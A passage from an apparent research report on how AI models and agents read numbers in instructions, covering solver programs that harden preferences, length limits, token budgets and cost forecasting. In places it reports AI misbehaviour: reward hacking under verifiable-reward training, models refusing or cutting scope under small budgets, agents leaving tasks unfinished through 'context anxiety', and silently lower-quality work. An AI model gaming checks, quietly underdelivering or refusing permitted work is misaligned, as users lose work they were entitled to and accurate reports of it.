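A model that keeps the preference soft might add a penalty of 0.5 for each unit of the gap. Sending 80 orders to A and 20 to B costs 140 plus a penalty of 30, for a total of 170. Sending 60 to A and 40 to B costs 180 plus a penalty of 10, for a total of 190, so the solver picks 80 and 20.

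The solver would have picked the same plan if the manager had never mentioned balance. Moving one order from A to B adds 2 to the cost and narrows the gap by 2, so the preference has no effect until the weight is above 1.

| How the model writes "balanced as far as possible" | Line A | Line B | Cost | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it out | 80 | 20 | 140 | 60 |
| Penalty of 0.5 per unit of gap | 80 | 20 | 140 | 60 |
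| Penalty of 1.5 per unit of gap | 60 | 40 | 180 | 20 |
| Lexicographic: smallest gap first, then cost | 60 | 40 | 180 | 20 |
| Hard constraint a = b | – | – | no plan | – |

The lexicographic version is probably closest to what she wrote, since "as far as possible" sets no point at which she would give up balance for other goals. So a model can avoid turning her preference into a hard constraint and still serve her badly, by giving balance too small a weight to affect the result.

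Suppose instead that the manager never asked for balance and wrote only, "We expect a gap of about 10." This is a forecast, so the agent should leave it out of the program. The cheapest plan sends 80 orders to A and 20 to B, and the agent should mention that the gap will be 60. It could add that no plan brings the gap below 20, because a gap of 10 would put 45 orders on line B, more than it can handle. The manager may have the wrong capacity in mind, and comparing her estimate with the plan can reveal this.

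A model that treats the estimate as a hard constraint writes |a − b| ≤ 10 and again finds no solution, so the failure is at least visible. If line B could take 50 orders, the solver would use the same formula to assign 55 orders to A and 45 to B at a cost of 190. It would report this plan as optimal, and the manager would pay 50 more than necessary to produce a gap she had only predicted.

### Hardening, softening and weakened equalities

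The production-line example comes from the *OptArgus* taxonomy, in which Li and colleagues describe 83 kinds of error in model-written programs. Their entry for hardening, "Turning a Preference into a Hard Constraint", describes a factory whose first goal is to fill its orders and whose second is to balance the workload as well as possible. The faulty program requires every line to carry exactly the same load. Li and colleagues note that the program may then disrupt delivery or raise costs to satisfy a secondary preference, or may find no plan at all.

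Their example of softening is a chemical plant where the stock I in a tank must never fall below a safety level S. The correct program includes the condition I ≥ S for every period. The faulty one replaces it with a penalty λ · max{0, S − I} added to the cost. If λ is small, the cheapest plan lets the stock fall below the safety level whenever that saves more on production than the penalty adds. Li and colleagues rank this among the most dangerous errors in industry. The solver gives no warning, because removing a condition makes the program easier to satisfy.

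They file both errors under the objective, the quantity to minimise or maximise, because the model has confused what belongs there with what belongs in the constraints. They file a third error under constraints: weakening "exactly" to "at most". If a machine must run in exactly one mode at a time, the number of selected modes has to equal 1. Writing "≤ 1" allows the machine to run in no mode, and writing "≥ 1" allows it to run in two. The condition is still hard, but the model has misread its direction. They also list the opposite mistake, in which a model writes "exactly" where the request had "at least" or "at most", and so rules out plans that the user would have accepted.

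None of the 83 entries is about an estimate. One with a similar-sounding title, "Treating an Approximate Constraint as an Exact One", describes code that uses a rough substitute for an exact condition. For example, the code might let a van drive between any two customers who are near each other, without checking that it can arrive on time.

The taxonomy also gives no rate for hardening. Experts examined 6,292 programs written by 13 models and found errors in the objective of 92 (1.5%). They recorded only the broad family of each error, so some of the 92 may be hardened preferences and others may be missing cost terms. Some hardened preferences may also be among the 571 constraint errors, since an overly strict condition fits that family too. The problems came from older test collections, which according to Goel and colleagues contain almost nothing but hard constraints, and that would leave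 models few preferences to harden.

### A benchmark with real preferences

Goel and colleagues built a benchmark called SoftOR to fill this gap. Its 355 problems come from four sources, which differ in how they indicate a preference's status and priority.

| Source | Problems | Typical signals |
|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | 180 | "must", "plan to", "would like" |
| COMPASS | 85 | "required", "preferred but not required" |
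| LexiBench | 75 | The same verbs, plus "more important than" and "above all" |
| Nurse Rostering | 15 | "slightly prefers", "strongly prefers", "far more serious" |

The travel problems are the most useful here because the reader has to infer from the verb whether something is a hard constraint or a preference. Goel and colleagues took their ranking of verbs from linguistics. Words of obligation such as "must", "need" and "cannot" mark a hard constraint. Words of intention such as "intend to" and "plan to" mark a strong preference, as do "should" and "important". Words of desire such as "prefer", "hope" and "ideally" mark a weak preference. The budget and the number of travellers are always hard constraints, whatever the verb.

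These rules have no category for forecasts. They always treat "should" as a strong preference, so "the migration should take about 20 tool calls" would count as one. Any expression the rules don't cover goes into the weakest class, and "we expect a gap of about 10" would probably go there too. None of the 180 travel problems needed that fallback. SoftOR can therefore show how often a model turns a preference into a hard constraint, but not how often it does so with an estimate.

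The researchers worked out the best achievable result for each problem in the benchmark, mostly by going through every valid plan. They counted an answer as correct if its plan matched that result at every priority level and on cost, so an answer can pass even if the formula behind it is wrong.

In one LexiBench problem, a conservation team has 29 crew-days to divide between erosion control, wetland repair, planting and trails, with at least one day for each. Its most important preference is to give erosion control and wetland repair at least 21 days combined. Its three lesser preferences are to use all 29 days, to give planting at least 10 and to give trails at least 10. A plan with 9 days for erosion control and wetland repair combined and 10 each for planting and trails would satisfy all three lesser preferences but not the most important one. The correct plan satisfies the most important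 one, which leaves at most 8 days for planting and trails, so the only lesser preference it can satisfy is using all 29 days.

If a model treated the preference for 21 days as a hard constraint, it would reach the same result and score full marks. The mistake would show only in a shorter season, such as one with 20 crew-days, where the hard version has no solution but the soft version still produces a plan that misses the preference and optimizes the remaining goals.

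### A form that separates rules from wishes

ASTOR, Goel and colleagues' method, makes the model put each requirement into a form with separate entries for hard constraints and preferences. The prompt contains a formal grammar that defines what the form may contain. The model first declares the data and the decisions, then writes each rule as a hard constraint and each wish as a soft one with a weight or a priority level. Ordinary code checks the form and turns it into a program for the solver, so all of the model's interpretive choices are in a single answer that a person can read without knowing the program code.

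The researchers compared ASTOR with five other methods, using Gemini 3.7 Flash, or Gemini 3.8 Flash for the harder nurse problems. In direct answering, the model works out the plan without a solver. In code generation, it writes the solver program straight away. Chain of thought adds a request to think step by step and write down the mathematical model. ORThought and Chain-of-Experts spread the work over several model calls.

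| Method | TravelPlanner | COMPASS | LexiBench | Nurse Rostering | All 355 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASTOR | 85.0% | 98.8% | 92.0% | 8 of 15 | 88.5% |
| Chain-of-Experts | 79.4% | 98.8% | 89.3% | 7 of 15 | 84.8% |
| Code generation | 76.1% | 98.8% | 89.3% | 9 of 15 | 83.7% |
| Chain of thought | 77.2% | 95.3% | 80.0% | 9 of 15 | 81.4% |
| ORThought | 80.0% | 96.5% | 66.7% | 8 of 15 | 80.0% |
| Direct answering | 75.0% | 56.5% | 5.3% | 0 of 15 | 52.7% |

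ASTOR solved 17 more problems than code generation, and the travel set accounts for 16 of them. In that set, only the verbs show whether a statement is a requirement or a preference. ASTOR's form seems to have helped mainly by keeping preferences from getting lost, rather than by keeping them from being turned into requirements. Plans from code generation satisfied 83.9% of the weak travel preferences, while ASTOR's satisfied 92.0%. Goel and colleagues report that the other methods often minimised cost at the expense of the stated priorities.

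ASTOR didn't help every model. The researchers repeated the comparison on 45 of the problems with three other models. With Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, a small model that doesn't reason before answering, code generation solved 20 problems and ASTOR only 12. With GPT-5, ASTOR led by 33 to 31, a difference well within chance, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro it tied with code generation and ORThought at 36. The form may be harder for a weak model to write than ordinary code, which is far more common in its training data, but the study didn't test this explanation.

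The form also helps only if it goes through the compiler. When the researchers gave the grammar to the direct-answering method as a reasoning aid, accuracy on the 45 problems stayed at 53.3%. On 435 conventional problems with almost no preferences, ASTOR scored 81.8%, close to the best rival's 82.3%.

### How often models harden a preference

An appendix to the same study gives the most direct count of hardening. Goel and colleagues checked how ASTOR had classified each requirement in the 180 travel problems, leaving out those that are always hard. It had turned 17 of 124 preferences (14%) into hard constraints and 5 of 116 hard constraints (4%) into preferences. Hardening was about three times as common as softening, a larger difference than chance would normally produce.

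The plan was still correct in 11 of the 17 cases of hardening, and none of the 5 softened constraints caused a failure. ASTOR failed on 27 travel problems in total, so hardening can explain at most 6 of those failures.

Most of the errors the researchers describe in detail are of other kinds. ASTOR gave six wrong answers on LexiBench. In five of them, it combined preferences and cost in one weighted sum, so a lower cost outweighed a preference that should have come first. For example, one buyer listed five equally important preferences for a laptop and wanted price used only to break ties. ASTOR kept all five preferences but weighed them against the price, and chose a laptop that satisfied three when another satisfied four. In the sixth wrong answer, the request had the form "we would sooner run without X than without Y", and ASTOR reversed the ranking by giving X the higher priority.

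One preference that ASTOR turned into a hard constraint came from a makerspace (a shared workshop), whose request called it "the one thing we will not trade". The benchmark classes it as the most important preference, but many people would read "will not trade" as a refusal to compromise, so counting this as an error is debatable at best.

The 14% is an imperfect guide to how often an agent would treat a soft number as a hard limit. The preferences are mostly about things like cuisine and room type, and few contain an amount. The prompt also told the model that some constraints might be soft and that it had to judge each one's strictness from the wording. Agents seldom get such a reminder, and without it they might treat more preferences as hard rules. But a model that has to put every requirement on a form may also treat some as hard that it would have handled sensibly in an ordinary task.

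Models may also drop constraints more often than they add them. On the 435 conventional problems, a wrong program usually gave a result better than the true optimum if it dropped a constraint, and a worse one if it added a constraint. ASTOR's wrong answers were better than the optimum in 43 cases and worse in 17, and every other method showed a similar ratio of about two to one. These problems had few preferences that could be mistaken for constraints, so the ratio is little evidence of how often models make that mistake, but it is a reason not to assume that models are generally too strict.

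### A numerical wish against a budget

*Flex-TravelPlanner* (Oh, Kim and Oh, 2025) tests preferences that contain a number. The model first planned a trip within a fixed budget. The user then added a wish, such as visiting a certain kind of restaurant "at least N times if possible". The researchers had set the budget too low to satisfy the wish in full, so the model should have kept to the budget and dropped the wish or satisfied only part of it. Over 134 trips, GPT-4o broke the budget to accommodate the wish in 59% of cases, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 61.9%.

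A model that plans this way treats the wish as a hard constraint and the budget as a soft one. It may have given weight to "at least N times" and ignored "if possible", but two other explanations are hard to rule out. The wish always came in the latest message, so the models may have favoured the newest request. They were also poor at keeping to budgets in general. On a separate set of 120 trips, where every requirement could be met, GPT-4o overspent in 53% of its plans when another requirement followed the budget. The two sets of trips differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the 59% came from bad planning. Both models date from 2024, and the figures shouldn't be applied to current models.

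### Why models might harden numbers

The first possible cause is the wording of the request. In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, Park, Lee and Choi (2025) added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to" to 445 everyday sentences that carry no real obligation. They then asked six models whether each sentence expressed an obligation. GPT-4o answered yes for 2% of the original sentences and 98% of the altered ones. Averaged over the models, the answer was yes for 86% of sentences with "must" and 79% of those with "should", so the models hardly distinguished the strict word from the mild one.

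People also react to these words, but less strongly. On a scale from 0 to 5 for obligation, they rated the plain everyday sentences 1.90 and the altered ones 3.33, while GPT-4o rated them 0.10 and 4.90. GPT-4o's ratings also varied much less between sentences than people's did, which suggests that they depended mostly on the word and little on the situation. The effect remained when Park and colleagues asked whether the sentence "mandates compliance in all cases". That question tests hardness more directly than the obligation rating does, since a sentence with "should" can be said to express an obligation in the grammatical sense, whatever it is about.

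This is good evidence that a cue word can change a model's judgement of status. The result plausibly extends to estimates such as "the migration should take about 20 tool calls", but the study didn't test them. The models judged sentences about ordinary conduct and didn't have to act on them. They were also older than the models in the SoftOR tests, where Gemini 3.7 Flash left 86% of the preferences soft after a reminder to look for the difference between preferences and hard constraints.

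Literal reading, as in the kettle experiments, is a weaker explanation, because an agent can read an estimate too exactly without treating it as a limit. If the agent does treat it as a limit, exact reading may make the error worse by leaving no margin, but none of the price experiments tested this.

Models can also get a number's status wrong by relying on what is usually true. *Light over Heavy* (2025), a study of software performance requirements, reports that language models misread the sentence "The server shall synchronize with the backup system every 2 hours." Two hours is a setting here, and neither a longer nor a shorter interval is better. The models took shorter to be better, as it is for most waiting times. They used general knowledge where it didn't apply, the reverse of their mistake with prices. The study offers this explanation for individual mistakes but didn't test it separately.

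Training is a more worrying possible cause, because it would affect every task. Developers often teach models to follow instructions by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model writes several answers, a program checks them, and training makes the answers that pass more likely. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) describes how to create the exercises by adding constraints that a function can check to ordinary instructions, while avoiding combinations that contradict each other. Exercises like these reward a model for treating every stated number as binding, and the checker has no way to reward it for recognising that a number was only a rough guide.

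Researchers have confirmed part of this. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) found that publicly released models satisfied more constraints after such training but gave worse answers, and that frontier models could earn full marks for responses with hardly any content. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) describes the same problem, in which models learn to meet the surface constraints while ignoring what the user wanted. An agent that cuts a necessary warning from a report to hit 800 words would fit that description.

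But a model that neglects quality may still have interpreted 800 correctly as a rough figure, and aimed for it because training rewarded doing so. Showing that the training causes hardening would require training two copies of a model, one only on binding numbers and the other on a mixture of limits, preferences and estimates, and then comparing what each does when a job overruns its estimate. Yoon and colleagues did show that the loss of quality is avoidable. They added a reward bonus for answers that remain a likely response to the underlying request, and models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters then satisfied more constraints while quality stayed near or above its earlier level.

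The terminology makes this research easy to misread. In *Step-by-Step Mastery*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2025) call a constraint "hard" if a program can check it and "soft" if it can't, as with tone or style. By their definition, "800 words, if you can manage it" is a hard constraint, because a program can count words. Training a model to follow "soft constraints" in their sense makes it better at matching a style, but there is no reason to think it would teach the model which numbers are negotiable.

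Benchmarks may add to the problem if they score every number as a rule, since developers tend to improve what they measure. Some recent ones do not. *Trip+* (2026), a test of travel-planning agents, checks the total cost against a budget only if the user has stated a maximum. It treats a price range in the user's profile as a preference.

Sometimes the request doesn't contain enough information to set the right weights. The nurse problems in SoftOR come from a scheduling benchmark that gives each shift request a weight of 1, 2 or 3 and adds a penalty of 100 for each missing nurse. Goel and colleagues replaced these numbers with phrases from "slightly prefers" to "far more serious", so the models had to choose their own weights. Code generation then found the best roster for 9 of the 15 problems. When given the original weights, it found the best roster for 14, and ASTOR improved from 8 to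 12.

The models may not have misread anything in the first version. Goel and colleagues point out that weights of 3, 14, 86 and 1,592 would put the wishes in the same order as 1, 2, 3 and 100. The phrases don't show which set the hospital intends. ASTOR's seven unsuccessful rosters obeyed every hard rule and were only 1 to 4 penalty points worse than the best possible. The experiment therefore shows that missing information about the strength of preferences leads to worse plans, which is related to but different from whether models mistake soft constraints for hard ones. None of these studies measured how often labelling a number as an estimate stops models from treating it as a hard constraint.

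Users don't always know in advance whether a wish is a preference or a hard requirement. When Lee and colleagues let people sort their requirements into hard and soft ones, five participants moved a preference to the hard list after seeing a plan that ignored it.

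## Limits on length, tokens, time and money in running agents

Some numbers in an instruction concern the agent's own work, such as the length of its report or the amount it may spend. A solver can check a finished plan against a budget before anyone acts on it, but a running agent has to apply the budget as it works, without knowing how much the rest of the job will use.

The usual measure of an agent's effort is the token, a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Models read and write in tokens, and the companies that host them usually charge by the token. Suppose the engineer adds "about 50,000 tokens" to his message about the migration. The agent could take this in four ways:

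| Reading | If the job needs 30,000 tokens | If the job needs 80,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast: he expects it to take about this much | Finishes at 30,000 | Finishes at 80,000 and mentions the overrun |
| Target: he would like it to come out near this | Finishes soon after 30,000, perhaps with some extra checks | Drops less important work to end near 50,000 |
| Quota: he wants all of it used | Spends another 20,000 on extras | Uses the 50,000 and has no reason to stop there |
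| Ceiling: he allows no more than this | Finishes at 30,000 | Stops by 50,000 and reports what is missing |

The forecast is an estimate, the target is a soft constraint, and the ceiling is a hard constraint. The word "about" makes a strict ceiling less likely, but it fits a forecast, a target or a quota. On a small job, an agent behaves much the same under every reading except the quota, so the engineer may not find out which reading it chose until a job overruns.

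To act on a target or a ceiling, the agent also needs to know how much of the stated amount is left and how much the rest of the job will take. Software can count what the agent has used, but the agent has to estimate what it still needs. It can get either figure wrong, and the result may look just like a misread instruction.

### Length limits that models understand but miss

Models can miss a word limit by a wide margin, even though its meaning is plain. In *LIFEBENCH*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave 26 models 360 writing tasks in English and Chinese, such as answering a question or summarising a document. They set each task at ten lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words (characters in Chinese), and presented each length as an exact target, a maximum and a minimum, which made 10,800 prompts.

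For "equal to", the score depends on the relative error d, which is the actual length minus the requested length, divided by the requested length:

- If the text is too short, the score is 100 · e^(5d).
- If the text is long enough or too long, the score is 100 · e^(−2d).

Zhang and colleagues penalize short texts more than long ones because a reader can delete extra words but can't supply missing ones. When the request is for 800 words, a text of 400 words scores 8 and one of 1,200 words scores 37. Closer to the target, a text of 760 words scores 78 and one of 870 words scores 84. The other two instructions are scored in a similar way, adapted to their requirements. The table gives the averages for five of the models.

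| Model | Equal to | At most | At least |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 75.4 | 99.5 | 97.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.0 | 96.1 | 95.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.4 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 97.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.1 | 82.3 | 71.8 |

Of the 26 models, 23 scored below 60 on "equal to". Nineteen scored above 90 on "at most", but only 6 did so on "at least". The high scores on "at most" are weak evidence of comprehension, since any short text satisfies a maximum. The lower scores on "at least" suggest that models more often write too little than too much, especially when asked for thousands of words. No model consistently scored above 40 on "equal to" when asked for 4,096 words or more.

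Models miss length targets partly because they miscount. When Zhang and colleagues asked the models to add a word count to each text, the counts were often wrong. Models tended to report too few words when they overshot a short target and too many when they fell short of a long one. GLM-4-9B-Chat, a small model, gave the number from the instruction even when its text had a different length, so it had evidently processed the number but not checked its text against it. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned before answering, it wrote a draft, counted the words and revised, which helped somewhat with short texts but failed with long ones.

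Some models stopped early or refused when asked for long texts. At 8,192 words, they did so in more than 10% of cases on average. In these cases the model had interpreted the length correctly but failed or refused to write that much, though someone who saw only the short text might conclude that it had treated the length as optional.

These models are now old, and an agent with tools can count its words with a one-line command. LIFEBENCH also has no instructions containing "about", so it can't show whether models miss an approximate length by more than an exact one.

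### A word limit in Claude Code

Obeying a length limit can also do harm. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April 2026, wrote a lot. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, this made the model better at hard problems but used more tokens. Anthropic therefore added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail".

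Anthropic introduced the line on 16 April, after several weeks of testing in which its evaluations showed no loss of quality. Users were already complaining about Claude Code by then, partly because of two unrelated changes. While investigating, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt to measure each one's effect, a method called ablation, and used a broader set of evaluations than before. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

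This line is a poor example of hardening because Anthropic wrote it as a limit. It opened with the words "Length limits", used the sign ≤, and allowed no exception to the 25-word limit on text between tool calls, so a model that kept to that limit was following the instruction correctly.

Because the limit on final answers had an exception, a model might have misread it by stopping at 100 words when the task called for 150. Anthropic published one result for the whole line, so it is unclear which of the two limits caused the harm. The limit on text between tool calls seems the more likely cause, because a model can use that text to work out what to do next, and 25 words leave little space for that. Anthropic reported no test of this explanation, and a request for brevity without numbers might have caused the same harm.

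The case is better evidence about testing than about the effect of the line itself, because a 3% drop on one evaluation is small and Anthropic says that the line hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes. Several weeks of tests missed the problem because they didn't include the evaluation that later revealed it. A numerical limit in an agent's prompt may therefore do harm even if a few familiar tests show no change.

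Anthropic has since moved away from such lines. Its *Prompting Claude Opus 5* recommends a short instruction to be focused and concise, with no word count. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*, also from Anthropic, reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations.

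### How a visible token budget works

A token budget shrinks as an agent works, while a word limit stays the same, so the agent needs a running count of the tokens left. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a feature that provides this count. The developer sets a total, and Anthropic's servers insert a countdown that the model can read as it works. The budget is advisory, meaning that no software enforces it.

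In Anthropic's worked example, a developer sets a budget of 100,000 tokens and asks for a security check of some code:

1. The model thinks and requests its first tool call, using 5,000 tokens. The countdown falls to about 95,000.
2. The developer's software runs the tool and returns 2,800 tokens of output. The model spends another 4,000 on thinking and a second tool call. The countdown falls to about 88,200.
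3. The second tool returns 1,200 tokens, and the model writes a report of 6,000. The countdown ends at about 81,000.

The job has used 19,000 tokens of the budget. The developer's software resends the whole conversation with every request, but the countdown includes each piece only once. It covers all new text the model reads from its tools and everything it writes, including its private reasoning.

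Anthropic calls the budget "a soft hint, not a hard cap". The model may go over it if stopping mid-action would be more disruptive than finishing. To enforce a maximum, the developer sets max_tokens, which cuts the response off at that number of tokens. This limit applies to each request, so a job with thirty requests can use up to thirty times that many tokens. To firmly limit the cost of the whole job, the developer needs a spending cap in the harness.

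Of the four readings, a task budget is closest to a target, and Anthropic describes it as something for the model to pace itself against. But the same page calls it an "advisory cap" and recommends it to developers who have a cost ceiling to enforce. A developer could easily misjudge how firm the number is.

A model given too small a token budget may refuse the job, cut its scope drastically or stop early with a partial result, according to the June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Task budgets*. Its example is a coding job that takes several hours but has a budget of 20,000 tokens, the smallest total the feature accepts. Anthropic advises developers who see unexpected refusals to raise the budget before they look for other causes. It gives no figures for how often models respond in these ways.

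Whether the model is wrong to refuse depends on what the developer meant by the limit, and the countdown doesn't show that. Refusing a job that needs far more than 20,000 tokens is sensible if that is all the developer can pay for, because starting it would waste the money. But if the limit was a careless guess, the work goes undone for no good reason.

Anthropic's advice on choosing the total reduces this risk. It recommends running a sample of typical jobs without a budget, recording how many tokens each one uses, and starting from the level that 99% of them stay under. If half of a team's jobs use more than 50,000 tokens and 1% use more than 140,000, this method gives a starting budget of 140,000. A developer who enters the typical figure of 50,000 instead is using a forecast as a target, and half the jobs will need more tokens than that.

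An agent can also interpret its instruction correctly but act on a wrong countdown. If the developer's software subtracts past spending from the budget while also resending the full conversation each time, the countdown falls too fast. Anthropic warns that the model then finishes earlier than the real budget requires.

### Finishing early on a wrong figure

A model's context window is all the text it can take into account at once, including its own answer. Some Claude models automatically received the window's total size at the start, such as 200,000 tokens, and the number of tokens used and remaining after each tool call. According to the June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Context windows*, this was meant to keep the model working to the end of a task without having to guess how much space it had left.

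One of these models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sometimes did the opposite. Cognition rebuilt its coding agent Devin around the model and reported in *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) that it summarised its progress, took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it estimated that its context window was nearly full, even with plenty of room left. Cognition called this "context anxiety". The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and its wrong estimates were very precise.

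Cognition told the model at the start of the prompt not to finish early, then repeated the instruction at the end because the first one wasn't enough. It also got good results by enabling a version of the model with a one-million-token window but capping its use at 200,000 tokens, so the usable space was the same as before. The model then worked normally, apparently because the larger window led it to act as if it had ample space.

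This is strong evidence that the figure influenced the model's behaviour, although Cognition published no rates or controlled comparison. It is weaker evidence that the model misread an instruction. A context window is a real limit, and Sonnet 4.5 was right to treat it as one but wrong about the amount. The user still ends up with an unfinished job, as they would if the model had turned an estimate into a limit, but explaining to the model what an estimate is wouldn't help.

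Engineers at Anthropic saw the same behaviour when they built a system for coding jobs that run for hours. Summarising the earlier conversation to free up space wasn't enough for Sonnet 4.5, so they had to clear the context completely and hand the work to a fresh agent with written notes. The behaviour largely disappeared with Claude Opus 4.5, and they dropped the handovers.

It persists in at least one later model. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, in very long sessions Fable 5 occasionally suggests starting a new session, offers to summarise and hand over, or trims its own work. It does this most often when the harness shows it a countdown of remaining tokens, so Anthropic advises developers to avoid displaying one where they can. Fable 5 also supports task budgets, which consist of such a countdown. Developers who use them presumably accept some risk that the model will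 trim its work in return for control over cost.

According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 still received the automatic countdown by December 2026, and Anthropic had retired Sonnet 4.5 on its own platforms. Other models see an explicit token budget only if the developer sets one or the harness displays it.

Agents also stop early when they have no countdown. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* reports that the model sometimes describes its next step instead of taking it, or asks permission for work the user has already requested. The recommended prompt includes a sentence against stopping because the session is long, but most of it deals with needless questions and unfulfilled promises. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* also lists early stopping in long agent prompts as a topic for Haiku 5.5. An agent that stops at call 20 may therefore have stopped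 for reasons unrelated to the 20 in its instructions.

An informal test suggests that tight token limits lower the quality of a model's work even when it finishes. *Does Claude get desperate when it's running out of tokens?*, a blog post based on 250 calls to Claude, reports that Claude silently did worse work in 20 to 44% of cases under pressure. This is weak evidence, because the sample is small and the blogger designed and built the experiment with help from Claude Code. A shorter, less thorough answer may also be the right response to a tight limit. The silence is a more reasonable complaint, because a colleague with too little time for a job would say what she had left out.

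### How well agents forecast their own costs

The other figure an agent needs is how much the rest of the job will take. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, measured how well agents predict it. They tested GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B on four kinds of task:

- Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes to targets on an 8×8 grid, with a cap of 2,500 tokens.
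- Search-R1 asks questions that take several searches to answer, with a cap of 3,500 tokens.
- SWE-bench consists of reported faults in real software projects, with a cap of 160 turns.
- Warehouse is a simulation of 24 weeks of stock management, built from a company's real data, with limits on money, time and storage space.

Each model first did the tasks without a budget, in 64 runs on SWE-bench and 128 on each of the others. Lin and colleagues then replayed every run to the same model. At each turn, they stopped to tell it how much it had used and ask how much more it would need. The model could give a range or answer that success was no longer possible. The researchers kept these questions out of the original runs because answering them takes tokens, which would have added to the usage they wanted to predict.

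For runs that ended in success, the score rewards ranges that are both correct and narrow. If R is the true remaining cost and the model's range runs from a to b, then:

- score = max(0, 1 − (b − a)/R) if R lies between a and b
- score = 0 otherwise

If the job needs another 10,000 tokens, a range of 9,000 to 11,000 scores 0.8 and a range of 8,000 to 12,000 scores 0.6. A range of 5,000 to 9,000 scores 0 because it misses the true value, and a range of 4,000 to 16,000 scores 0 because it is too wide.

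Most ranges did not contain the true cost. On SWE-bench, the share that did was between 6.5% for Qwen and 44.3% for GPT-5.2. The highest share on any benchmark was Gemini's 50.2% on Warehouse. The models that completed the most tasks weren't reliably the best forecasters, and the correlation between the two abilities was about 0.35. On Search-R1, for example, Opus solved more tasks than Sonnet, but 23.1% of its ranges contained the true cost, compared with 36.5% of Sonnet's.

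In each of the 20 combinations of five models and four tasks, the models underestimated more often than they overestimated, and this held at every stage of the runs. Weaker models were more optimistic than stronger ones, which fits overconfidence better than caution about hard tasks.

Seeing more of the run didn't reliably help models judge whether the task was still feasible. Lin and colleagues compared scores for these judgements at the first turn with scores over the whole run. On a scale of 0 to 100, Gemini's score on Sokoban was 21.9 points higher over the whole run, while Qwen's on SWE-bench was 12.5 points lower.

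When a run was going to fail, the models predicted failure late. After using 60% of the budget, they still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time, and that share dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Suppose the engineer said that anything beyond 50,000 tokens would be wasted on his migration. If the run was going to fail, an agent like these would probably still predict success at 30,000 tokens and start to predict failure somewhere after 40,000.

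Even late warnings can save money. Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if software had stopped each run the first time the model classed the task as impossible. The last column of the table shows the share of estimates on successful runs in which the task was wrongly classed as impossible.

| Model | Failed runs stopped | Tokens saved on failed runs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
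| GPT-5.2 Instant | 124 of 215 | 64.1% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 123 of 221 | 55.7% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 101 of 183 | 49.6% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 140 of 306 | 38.8% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62 of 169 | 28.2% | 2.2% |

The false alarms would have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. A company that runs thousands of cheap searches might accept that loss, but the engineer with a half-moved database probably wouldn't.

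The savings look too large for warnings that come only in the last fifth of a run. The likely reason is that the rule stops a run at the first "impossible" estimate, which sometimes comes early, while most of the estimates around it are still "feasible". With GPT-5.2, the rule stopped 58% of failed runs and saved 64% of the tokens used in all failed runs, so the stopped runs must also have been longer than average. Savings were largest on Warehouse and SWE-bench. There were almost none on Search-R1, where runs are so short that they usually end before any warning.

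In Warehouse, the only one of the four tasks with budgets in money and time, Lin and colleagues compared the models with a simple formula that multiplies the average amount used per turn so far by the total number of turns, then subtracts what the agent has already used. The models usually beat the formula when predicting storage space, but for money the formula was often just as good. It might therefore be better to project an agent's spending with a line of code, at least when costs are fairly steady.

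An agent that treats a number as a ceiling should continue only while it expects the remaining work to fit within the remaining allowance. Sonnet 4.5 reportedly stopped too soon because it underestimated the allowance, whereas the models in BAGEN would have continued too long because they underestimated the work. Telling a model it has plenty of room may fix the first problem, but it won't correct a low forecast of the remaining work and might encourage the agent to use even more of its allowance on a hopeless task.

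The comparison is loose because the evidence on Sonnet 4.5 comes from developers' experience with live agents, while BAGEN asked for forecasts in replayed runs where nothing depended on the answer. BAGEN also gave the models no estimate from a user, so it can't show how they would read "about 50,000 tokens". It does show that they would be poor at noticing that 50,000 won't be enough.

Some of this ability is easy to teach. Lin and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on examples of correct estimates for Sokoban, and its accuracy in judging whether the task was still feasible rose from 25.5% to about 90%. Estimating ranges was harder. The share of the model's ranges that contained the true value rose from 10.5% to 47%, and only after a further round of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning without the examples taught the model to call everything impossible or to answer in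 an invalid format. The learned skills were also largely specific to the task, and estimators trained on one task kept only 17 to 36% of their score when tested on another.

### Training agents to keep to a stated budget

An agent that forecasts better may still exceed its budget. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) trained agents directly to stay within one. The experiments used two small Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, mostly on AppWorld, a test in which the agent carries out everyday requests by writing programs that operate simulated apps. The budget was a number of tokens, app calls or steps, and the agent saw the total and the remaining amount at every turn.

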